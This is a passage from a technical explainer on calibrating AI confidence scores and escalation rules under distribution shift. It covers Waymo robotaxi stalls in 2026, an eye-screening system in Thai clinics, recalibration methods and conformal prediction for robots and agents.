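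On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove, before deployment, that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic during major events (KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes his letter). The blackout marker could not have helped, because the signals were working and the crowds and traffic caused the trouble.

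### Flooded streets in November 2026

Waymo had recalled its cars in May for driving into floodwater. When a record storm hit San Francisco on November 18, some stopped at the water instead. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that one halted in front of a manhole spouting water. It blocked one of the few passable lanes, and the woman who filmed it said this lane was the shallowest.

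Another rider spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling. A third car stopped in a flooded intersection, and remote staff got it into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). The mayor said at least five cars got stuck.

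The third car may have driven too far into the water, but the first two seem to have been too cautious. Stopping is much better than being swept into a creek, but a car stopped in the only usable lane endangers other people.

Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but it suspended service only after 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking streets. Five days later, it paused at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storm (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026)). Taking the fleet off the road early prevents the surge, but it requires a forecast, and there was none for the substation fire.

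### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A change in conditions can also overload people slowly. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and the system checked the photographs for retinal damage that can lead to blindness. To avoid wrong results, it did not grade photographs below a certain quality.

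Many clinics had no dark room, so the photographs were often worse than the system required. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. The rule was to refer patients with rejected images to an eye specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. For some patients, this meant a long trip and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Nurses were also frustrated when the system rejected images they thought a person could read.

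Refusing to grade a poor photograph is sensible for one patient, but across a country it can use up the time of the specialists the system was supposed to relieve. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. If each person had one photograph a year and the system rejected 21% of the photographs, each ophthalmologist would get about 630 extra referrals a year.

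The system also needed an internet connection. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

### A default for when no one answers

An "ask when unsure" rule is incomplete unless it also covers what the system does while it waits for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith connects this to the official levels of driving automation. He argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition" while it waits, but arguably at the lower level 3 if it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

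Besides crossing or asking, a car can often pull over. Suppose that blocking a lane carries a penalty of 1 per minute and pulling over carries a penalty of 5. The car should then ask if it expects to wait less than five minutes, and pull over if it expects to wait longer. In the example, the wait is two seconds on an ordinary day, so the car should ask. During the surge it is 34 minutes, so the car should pull over. To apply this rule, the car needs an estimate of the current wait, and it has to decide before it enters the intersection, while it still has somewhere to stop.

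The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. Robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during the outage, and Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. If five cars are stuck behind one, helping the first car may free all six, while helping the last frees none. He also notes that a power cut could take down wireless communications, and then no car could get help, however many assistants were on duty. A car's default behavior therefore has to work without contact with the company.

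The safe default depends on the task. A coding agent that gets no reply can usually save its work and wait. In the Utah pilot, an unanswered escalation leaves a patient without a renewed prescription. That does little harm if the patient has two weeks of tablets left, but someone who runs out of blood pressure medicine tomorrow may be better off with a short emergency supply than waiting.

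## Recalibrating with few or no labels from the new conditions

A safe default limits the harm while a system waits for an answer, but how often it asks and which errors it lets through still depend on its confidence score. An operator who suspects that the score no longer matches accuracy can try to correct it. The method depends on whether the operator can get a few labeled cases from the new conditions, only unlabeled inputs, or no data.

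Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, compared several of these methods on the same data, using eight small language models as judges. Each judge read a question, a proposed answer and a reference answer, and wrote the probability that the proposed answer was right. The eight tasks included math problems, programming and summaries, with 40 answers each. For every judge and every ordered pair of tasks, the researchers used labeled answers from the first task as the old data and tested the corrected scores on the second. The last column of the table gives the share of these 448 transfers in which a correction made the Brier score worse than no correction.

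| Correction | Needed from the new task | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New temperature | 16 labeled answers | −0.171 | 9% |
| New Platt scaling | 16 labeled answers | −0.136 | 12% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | unlabeled questions | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with a base-rate correction | unlabeled scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature from seven other tasks | nothing | −0.163 | 17% |
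| Temperature from one other task | nothing | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from one other task | nothing | −0.052 | 34% |

The unadjusted scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always writing 0.5. The best correction only brought the average down to about 0.243, so most of the gain came from pulling extreme scores towards the middle, and the corrected scores were hardly more useful than a constant 0.5. Their AUROC stayed at 0.611 because temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking.

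Platt scaling did worse than temperature scaling because its constant term can carry over the old task's success rate. If 90% of the old answers were right and the judge's scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, Platt scaling moves every score towards 0.9, even if only 40% of the new answers are right. In a fifth of the fits on an old task, the slope was almost zero, so the corrected scores were nearly constant. A large temperature moves scores towards 0.5 instead, which is a safer guess for an unknown task.

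### A few labeled cases

An operator who has labels from the new conditions can refit the temperature, as long as the labeled cases are a representative sample of the new ones. The cases that the agent escalated aren't representative, because they all have low confidence scores, so someone also has to check some of the cases it settled alone.

Measuring accuracy precisely takes many more than 16 labels. If a share p of the cases in a confidence group is right, the number of labeled cases needed to estimate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

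n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m².

For an accuracy near 75% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 288 cases. A margin of 10 points takes 72. Each group needs its own sample, so checking five groups to within 5 points could take 1,440 cases. An agent with a threshold of 0.98 needs a much smaller margin, and estimating an accuracy of 98% to within one point takes about 753 cases. If a reviewer checks five cases a day, 16 labels take three or four days and 288 take eight weeks, by which time the conditions may have changed again.

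A temperature needs fewer labels because it is a single number fitted to all the cases together, but it is still a rough estimate. The two-class model's temperature gave every answer a score of 0.80, and its accuracy then fell to 60%. With 16 new labels, the refitted score would typically miss the true accuracy by about 12 points, compared with 20 for the old score. If accuracy had fallen only to 75%, the old score would be off by 5 points and the refitted one typically by 11. Refitting would then need about 75 labels to be the better choice.

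This may explain why Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, got a worse result from 20 labels than Afrin and Shihab did from 16. After they fitted a temperature to 20 labeled questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the subjects of MMLU rose from 0.063 to 0.079 for Google's PaLM 2 and from 0.109 to 0.120 for Meta's LLaMA-65B. These models were fairly well calibrated to begin with, whereas the judges had an ECE of 0.393. Li and colleagues also chose the temperature that minimized ECE on the 20 questions, and ECE is very noisy with so few cases.

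Better judges still benefited from new labels in Afrin and Shihab's study. For four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made scores worse in 55% of transfers, while fitting it on 16 new labels lowered the Brier score by 0.118 on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started with a Brier score of 0.232, Platt scaling fitted on another task raised the score by 0.052, and fitting it on new labels lowered the score by the same amount.

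An operator could instead use the labels to check whether the old correction still works. Afrin and Shihab tested a statistical certificate that does this by comparing accuracy and average score before and after the conditions changed. It never wrongly rejected a correction, but even with 1,024 labels per task it caught only 13% of the bad ones. The change in accuracy alone was also a poor predictor of how much Platt scaling hurt. The correlation was 0.25, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

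An agent can refit a temperature in a fraction of a second, so it could do this automatically each time a new batch of checked cases arrived. The delay comes from waiting for reviewers to check the cases.

### A handful of unlabeled examples

Li and colleagues also developed a method that needs only a few questions from the new conditions, without their answers. It relies on the fact that a model can be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another. In one of their examples, a model had an ECE of 0.02 on five subjects combined but a higher ECE on each subject separately.

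One approach trains a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, to read 20 questions and predict how reliable the first model's confidence would be on similar questions. It outputs a precision curve, which gives the share of answers above a given confidence that are correct. If the curve gives 84% for answers above 0.7 and 91% for those above 0.8, an operator who wants at least 90% accuracy sets the threshold at 0.8.

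The training data came from questions with known answers in many subjects. The researchers mixed the subjects in random proportions, for example 80% algebra and 20% virology, and computed the true curve for each of 20,000 mixtures. Training penalized the second model five times as much for overestimating precision as for underestimating it, so its estimates tended to be cautious. Its thresholds met a 90% target in 85% of new mixtures, compared with 68% when the penalties were equal.

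The next table gives the share of new mixtures in which a threshold met the 90% target, and the share of the model's right answers that it kept. The unseen domains are combinations of language and genre that the second model had not trained on. They come from XNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Source of the threshold | MMLU, target met | MMLU, right answers kept | Unseen domains, target met | Unseen domains, right answers kept |
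|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curve for all subjects | 64% | 88% | 63% | 70% |
| 20 labeled questions | 47% | 86% | 43% | 69% |
| Prediction from 20 unlabeled questions | 85% | 80% | 74% | 67% |
| True curve | 100% | 85% | 100% | 72% |

Thresholds set with 20 labeled questions were worse than those set with 20 unlabeled ones, because the second model could also use thousands of labeled questions from other subjects. With only five unlabeled questions, it still met the target on MMLU 81% of the time.

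The predicted curve also reduced PaLM 2's average ECE on MMLU from 0.063 to 0.053 and LLaMA-65B's from 0.109 to 0.074. But for PaLM 2, the unadjusted scores were better calibrated than the corrected ones in 38% of the mixtures. Setting the threshold so that answers above it are 90% accurate on average also isn't the rule that minimizes cost, since answers just above the threshold may be right only 70% of the time. To minimize cost, an operator would first have to convert the curve into the accuracy at each score, as the researchers did to compute ECE.

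The method assumes that the model's reliability can be predicted from the questions. That is plausible for a new mix of known subjects, but less plausible for a new kind of task. The experiments cover only questions with a fixed set of answers. An agent could run the method while working, using a user's first few requests as the sample, if its operator had already built a large labeled collection and trained the second model.

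### Importance weighting

When many unlabeled inputs are available, an operator can give old labeled cases more weight if they resemble the new ones. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, define the weight of an input x as

w(x) = Pr(x in the new conditions) ÷ Pr(x in the old conditions).

If the right answer for each input stays the same and every new input also had some chance of occurring before, the weighted average loss on old cases equals the average loss on new ones. Any recalibration method can therefore use the weighted cases as if they came from the new conditions.

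For the bird app's photographs with a score of 0.9, the weights are 0.4 for daylight and 4 for dusk. In the old data, there were five daylight photographs for every dusk one, and the app was right about 95% and 65% of them. The weighted accuracy is

(5 × 0.4 × 0.95 + 1 × 4 × 0.65) ÷ (5 × 0.4 + 1 × 4) = 0.75,

which is the app's actual accuracy in winter.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, so engineers usually train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each, an input that the classifier gives a probability c of being new gets the weight c ÷ (1 − c). A dusk photograph would get c = 0.8 and a weight of 4. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) describes two methods that then fit a temperature to the weighted cases. One minimizes the weighted Brier score, and the other minimizes a weighted ECE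 with extra terms to reduce bias and variance.

The method becomes unreliable when old and new inputs barely overlap. The effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. With 500 daylight and 100 dusk photographs, it is 214. If the old data had only six dusk photographs among 600, each would need a weight of about 67, and the effective size would drop to 13. The app's corrected score would depend mostly on whether it got those six right. For infrared photographs, which the old data lacked, the weight would be infinite. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that the usual assumption of bounded weights may not hold.

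Pampari and Ermon tried to make the two sets of inputs overlap by computing the importance weights from a network layer trained to represent both sets similarly. Their network was trained on one collection of handwritten digits and correctly classified about 70% of the digits in another, taken from mail. A temperature fitted without the weights left the network poorly calibrated on the second collection. Fitting the temperature with the weights worked nearly as well as fitting it with labels from that collection.

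Afrin and Shihab first tested importance weighting on simulated covariate shifts, where they knew the true weights. In a strong shift, it reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as low as with the true weights. In transfers between real tasks, it made no difference. A simple classifier based on the words in the questions could typically separate the old task from the new one perfectly, so no old question resembled the new ones.

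The effective sample size did not reveal this. It was 23.9 out of a possible 24, probably because the old questions were all about equally unlike the new ones and so got nearly equal weights. An operator should therefore also check how well the classifier separates old questions from new ones. An agent could update the weights after each batch of requests, but it would need a rule to stop using them when the classifier separates the two almost perfectly.

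### Estimating new base rates

Under label shift, an operator who knows the new frequency of each answer can correct the scores with the odds formula. The clinic's fever calculation shows how to estimate that frequency from unlabeled inputs. Lipton and colleagues' 2018 method does the same using the classifier's own answers instead of the symptom. The operator compares how often the software answers "flu" in January with how often it did so in July among patients with flu and among those without it.

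Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that uses the probabilities instead of the answers. It corrects every patient's probability with the current estimate of the base rate, takes the average as the new estimate, and repeats. In the fever example, the July probabilities of flu are 50% with a fever and 6% without. Their average over January's patients, half of whom have a fever, is 28%. Correcting the probabilities for a base rate of 28% instead of July's 20% and averaging again gives 35%. The next round gives 40%, and the estimate eventually settles at 50%.

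Both methods assume that patients with the same illness look the same as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes that the ratio of new to old frequencies can also weight each labeled case, so the operator can refit a model instead of adjusting its outputs.

If the assumption is wrong, the correction can make good scores worse. For example, if covariate shift caused the rise in fevers, the software's July scores are still right. But either method would estimate that half of all patients have flu, when the true share is 28%, and would raise the flu probability for patients with a fever from 50% to 80%.

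In Afrin and Shihab's experiments with simulated label shift, Saerens and colleagues' method reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and knowing the true base rates would have reduced it to 0.173. In transfers between real tasks, the method was the only one compared that made scores worse on average. An agent could easily run it on its own recent confidence scores, but automating it is risky because the calculation produces a base rate whether or not the label-shift assumption holds.

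### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some operators may only want to know whether accuracy has fallen enough to stop the system. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, uses labeled old cases to set a confidence threshold. If the model answered 85% of 1,000 old cases correctly, the threshold is the score that 850 of those cases exceed, say 0.72. If 700 of 1,000 new cases score above 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

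This threshold is used only for estimation and is separate from the threshold for escalation. The method is also less sensitive to inflated scores than averaging them, since raising every score by the same amount in both old and new data doesn't change the estimate. The next table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, with average confidence after temperature scaling for comparison.

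| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or stylized images | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, distorted images | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews from new users | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

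In the last four rows, each broad class contains several narrower ones. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to classify others. An error of 11 to 18 points on such inputs makes the estimate too inaccurate for deciding whether an agent may continue alone, and it occurs in the conditions where the operator most needs one.

Garg and colleagues also describe a case in which the method overestimates accuracy. A classifier uses one clue that indicates the answer and another that only tended to accompany it in the old data. The estimates stay accurate if the second clue becomes less reliable, but they are too high if the first becomes weaker in the new data.

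A model's accuracy under new conditions can be worked out from old labeled data and new inputs only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and answers. Afrin and Shihab show how large the error of a recalibrated score can be when two relations are possible. For example, if the new cases all look the same and the model could be right on either 25% or 75% of them, any corrected score will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two situations.

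An agent could update the estimate continuously with almost no extra computation. A sharp fall suggests that something has changed, so the estimate is useful as an alarm. A steady estimate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The shop's software, for example, would keep getting the same high estimate even though its returns policy is outdated.

### Preparing without data from the new conditions

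Before deployment, an operator can fit the correction on several different tasks or sites and hope that the next one resembles them. In Afrin and Shihab's comparison, a temperature fitted on the seven other tasks did almost as well on average as one fitted to 16 new labels, though it made the scores worse about twice as often. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues call it "highly impractical" to require labeled data from several domains that reliably represent future shifts (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025).

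Correcting scores can also disrupt an escalation rule if its threshold stays the same. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on the seven other tasks and let the judges accept every answer with a score of at least 0.5. The correction lowered many scores to just below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 on their scale.

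Roschewitz and colleagues tested recalibration without labels from the new conditions. They used eight sets of images with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new places. For single networks, adding photographs of textures, such as fabric or stone, to the recalibration data helped most. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well, even for medical tasks unrelated to the textures.

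Photographs of textures belong to none of the model's classes, so recalibrating on them probably favors lower confidence everywhere. That helps an overconfident network on shifted data, but it often made calibration worse on familiar images. It could also harm the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues studied. For ensembles, recalibrating on textures often worsened calibration on shifted images as well, and recalibrating each member normally before averaging worked better.

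Methods designed specifically for shift did not clearly beat plain temperature scaling with textures. One of them, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature for each case according to its distance from known examples. This suits an agent because it works on one request at a time. In these tests it helped considerably on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue samples and changed little on many of the other sets.

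### Agreement between two answers

For language models, a second answer can partly replace a label. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* introduces BASC, which uses two answers to each of a few hundred questions and no answer key. It fits a rising step function that maps a confidence score to how often the two answers agree on questions with similar scores. If they agree on 70 of 100 questions with a score near 0.9, the new score is about 0.7. Once the function is fitted, the model answers each new question only once.

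The BASC-TP version corrects the token probabilities directly. BASC-L first learns a new score from the model's internal activations, then corrects that score in the same way. The researchers tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The uncorrected token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.197. When the unlabeled questions came from the same set as the test questions, BASC-L reduced this to 0.083 and BASC-TP to 0.069. A similar method that used the correct answers reached 0.051.

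They then fitted the correction on one kind of question and tested it on another. For the language shift, they used math problems in eight languages and fitted the correction on one group of languages at a time. The table gives the average ECE.

| Score | New languages | New math dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Written confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
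| BASC-TP | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC-L | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

BASC-TP had the lowest ECE on familiar questions, but it did worse than the raw token probabilities when the test moved from one math dataset to another. The researchers suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement varies across datasets. BASC-L did better than the raw probabilities in all three tests, though only slightly on math.

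An operator with unlabeled requests from the new conditions could avoid relying on such a transfer by having the agent answer some recent requests a second time when it is idle and refit the correction without involving a person. This is easy for questions, but a second attempt at a task such as rebooking a flight would have to run in a copy of the booking system, or the customer might end up with two tickets.

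The method assumes that a model's answers are usually right when they agree with each other. The assumption holds less well for question answering, where agreement among 100 answers had an ECE of 0.141, than for math, where the ECE was 0.035. If the shop used a language model that still followed the old policy, two answers to a request on day 45 would both be refusals, and BASC would treat their agreement as a reason for high confidence.

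## Conformal prediction and its guarantee under shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides a kind of guarantee about error rates that recalibration doesn't, since a recalibrated score is still an estimate. The method leaves the model's scores unchanged and returns a set of answers for each case, built so that a chosen share of the sets contains the right answer. An agent can act when the set has one answer and ask for help when it has several.

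### Building the sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs cases with known answers that the model didn't train on. For each case, the operator computes a nonconformity score, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. Suppose the makers of the bird app have 99 such photographs and accept an error rate of 10%.

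1. They compute the 99 scores and sort them.
2. They take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, the app returns every species with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the cutoff's position among n calibration scores, ranked from highest to lowest probability, as (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. If the app gives a photograph 0.70 for herring gull and 0.20 for common gull, both pass, so the app asks the user. If it gives 0.88 for robin, no other species can reach 0.15, so it answers "robin".

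The new photograph also has a nonconformity score, although nobody can compute it without knowing the species. If the photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the prediction set includes the right species. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces larger sets, but they still contain the right species 90% of the time.

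The argument needs exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but it fails if the old cases are summer photographs and the new one is a winter photograph.

The 90% guarantee is an average over cases. If 80% of the photographs show birds in daylight and the sets contain the right species for 97% of those, the sets for the other 20%, taken at dusk, can contain the right species only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90). The guarantee is also an average over the calibration cases the makers might have collected. With 99 calibration cases, the app's true coverage (the share of its sets that contain the right answer) typically differs from 90% by about three points.

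### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, has the model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". KnowNo scores each option by the probability the model gives its letter, and uses 400 labeled scenarios to set the threshold. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the options to a person.

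A task with several steps breaks exchangeability, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole run as one case and scored it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. A single threshold then covers every step.

The researchers tested the robots on single tasks in an office kitchen, such as putting a bowl in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal, and on sorting toy food in several steps. The targets were 85% for the kitchen tasks and 75% for the sorting. For comparison, they used a "running total" rule, which added options, most probable first, until their probabilities reached a set total. They tuned that total so that both rules would choose the right plan equally often.

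| Rule | Kitchen, right plan | Kitchen, task completed | Kitchen, asked for help | Sorting, right plan | Sorting, task completed | Sorting, steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Running total | 87% | 75% | 81% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the plan, but the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than targeted because the guarantee doesn't cover carrying out the plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

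The system needed a lot of help, asking at least one question in 92% of the sorting runs. Its planner was a 2023 model that chose the right plan in the kitchen only 62% of the time by itself, so a better model would probably ask less. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last two letters, plan success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%.

An operator should also note that the guarantee covers all tasks together, so the error rate can be higher on those the robot does alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone on about 33 tasks in 100 and ended up with a wrong plan in 13. If all 13 were among the 33, it would have been wrong in about 39% of the decisions that nobody saw, while still meeting its 85% target. When the robot asks a person to choose from several options and the right one is missing, the person can at least notice.

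Later systems keep the same structure. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses conformal prediction when fine-tuning the planning model and also scores a mission by its worst step. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions. Its score penalizes leaving out any suitable option, which encourages the model to ask about all the plausible choices instead of guessing what the user wants.

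Scoring a whole run at once handles the dependence between its steps, but new runs must still come from the same source as the calibration runs. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration data in the home where it will work. Labeling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for multi-step tasks.

### Coverage after a shift

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested conformal prediction on new cases whose inputs were distributed differently from the calibration data. They used 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, each with five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. They trained a simple model on a quarter of the data, used another quarter to set the conformal threshold for 90% coverage, and kept the rest for testing. To create the shift, they sampled from the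 test data in a way that favored low frequencies and high values of one other input.

Over 5,000 random splits, coverage averaged 90.2% on the ordinary test cases and 82.2% on the shifted ones. Nothing in the method's output would have shown this drop, because the width of the prediction intervals was set using the old data and did not change.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Their repair uses the density ratio w(x), the same ratio of new to old frequency that importance weighting needs. Each calibration case gets a share of the total weight:

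share of case i = w(xᵢ) ÷ (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The new input x also gets a share of the weight, w(x) divided by the same total, which counts as if x's score were infinitely high. The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the weight.

Suppose 84 of the bird app's 99 photographs were taken in daylight and 15 at dusk, and that in winter each daylight photograph has a weight of 0.4 and each dusk photograph a weight of 4. Nine scores lie above the old threshold, six of them from dusk. When a new dusk photograph comes in, the total weight, including its own, is 84 × 0.4 + 15 × 4 + 4 = 97.6. The weight above the old threshold is 6 × 4 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 = 29.2, or 30% of the total instead of 10%. To bring that share back to 10% or less, the app has to raise the threshold until at most one dusk score lies above it. More species then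 pass, and the app asks more often.

In the airfoil test, weighting the cases by the true ratios brought coverage back to 90.8%, and using ratios estimated from unlabeled inputs gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The test was favorable because it had only five input variables and one of the two estimation methods exactly matched the form of the shift.

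If a kind of input is rare in the old data, a new example can have so much weight that the threshold becomes infinite. With six dusk photographs among 600, each had a weight of about 67, so a new one would have 10% of the total. If the makers wanted an error rate of 5%, every species would pass the threshold and the app would ask about every dusk photograph, which is the right response to having almost no evidence.

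Estimated weights can hide this signal. In the airfoil test, one of the classifiers that separated old inputs from new ones sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made the input's weight infinite. The researchers capped the probability at 0.99 to avoid numerical problems, but a cap can also turn "always ask" into a finite threshold based on hardly any similar cases.

Even moderate ratios can weaken a guarantee substantially. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which inputs in one small region become 21 times as common while the rest hardly change. Any guarantee that scales with the largest ratio is then only as strong as it would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller, which for the bird app means fewer than five photographs.

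As *KMM-CP* (2026) explains, the method assumes, like importance weighting in general, that the right answer for a given input hasn't changed and that no entirely new kinds of input appear. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that weighting also works for label shift if the ratio is taken over answers instead of inputs. For the shop with the longer returns period, however, the requests hadn't changed, so every weight would be 1 and the sets would still contain only "refuse".

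### Adjusting after every case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. They change the error rate that the method aims for after each case, depending on whether the last set contained the right answer:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

Here α is the long-run error rate the operator wants, and α_t is the rate used to build the set for case t. The term err_t is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.10 and Gibbs and Candès's γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t stays level when 10% of the sets miss.

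The guarantee follows from the fact that α_t can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the sets contain every answer, so there are no misses and it rises again. If it goes above 1, the sets are empty, every case is a miss and it falls. Adding up all the updates over T cases gives

α_(T+1) − α_1 = γ × (T × α − number of misses).

The left side is bounded, so the average error rate must come close to α. It differs from α by at most

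(the larger of α_1 and 1 − α_1, plus γ) ÷ (T × γ).

This holds for any sequence of cases, including one with concept shift. If the shop's software received feedback that its refusals were wrong, α_t would fall until the sets also included "approve" and the software began to ask for help. But the average error rate can take a long time to settle. Starting from α_1 = 0.10, the bound is 181 ÷ T, so the average could still be 18 percentage points from the target after 1,000 cases. The bound falls to one point after about 18,000 cases.

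An average miss rate isn't enough when conditions change suddenly. Suppose that from one case to the next, the sets go from missing 10% of right answers to missing 30%, and that α_t has to drop from 0.10 to 0.033 to bring the rate back to 10%. With a step size of 0.005, that drop takes about 13 more errors than the operator allowed for (0.067 ÷ 0.005). If the miss rate falls in proportion to α_t, it is still about 20% after 46 cases and 15% after 92.

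A larger step shortens this stretch but makes the method overreact to a few misses. With γ = 0.05, the agent would make only one or two extra errors, but three misses in a row would push α_t from 0.10 to below zero. The agent would then ask about everything for a while, even if the misses were due to chance. An agent could also meet the long-run average error target by asking about nine cases in ten and getting the tenth wrong.

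Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed threshold clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage strayed from 90% no more than chance alone would explain. But they averaged coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so 13 extra errors in a window would lower the average by less than three points.

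They also replayed the 2020 U.S. election night, predicting vote totals in about 3,000 counties that reported one time zone after another. The fixed method's coverage dropped whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that online conformal methods adapt slowly because they leave earlier predictions unchanged. Its method recomputes those predictions whenever a new outcome arrives. The resulting prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target.

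### Feedback only on escalated cases

Gibbs and Candès point out that their method is specific to settings where the true outcome always becomes known, as with stock prices and vote counts. Its formula needs err_t, which records whether the prediction set missed the true answer, for every case. An agent that asks for help only when several answers remain in the set learns err_t for the cases it hands over, but seldom for the ones it settles alone.

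Updating α_t only on cases where feedback arrives can move it the wrong way. Suppose an agent with a 10% target settles 60 of 100 cases alone and gets 15 wrong. It asks a person about the other 40, and in two of those the person finds that the right answer isn't in the prediction set. The true miss rate is 17%, so α_t should fall by 7γ. But the agent sees only two misses in 40 cases, a rate of 5%, so α_t rises by 2γ. The prediction sets then shrink, the agent asks less often, and more of its errors go unseen.

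Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to several kinds of partial feedback. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a system that learns the right answer only if its prediction set contains it. For example, someone searching for a document can point to it only if the search returned it. Their method assumes that all cases come from the same distribution, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the setting to data that can change arbitrarily. In both, the system learns something from every set it returns, because a missing reply means that the right answer wasn't in the set. An agent acting alone can't draw that conclusion, because it may get no reply for many other reasons.

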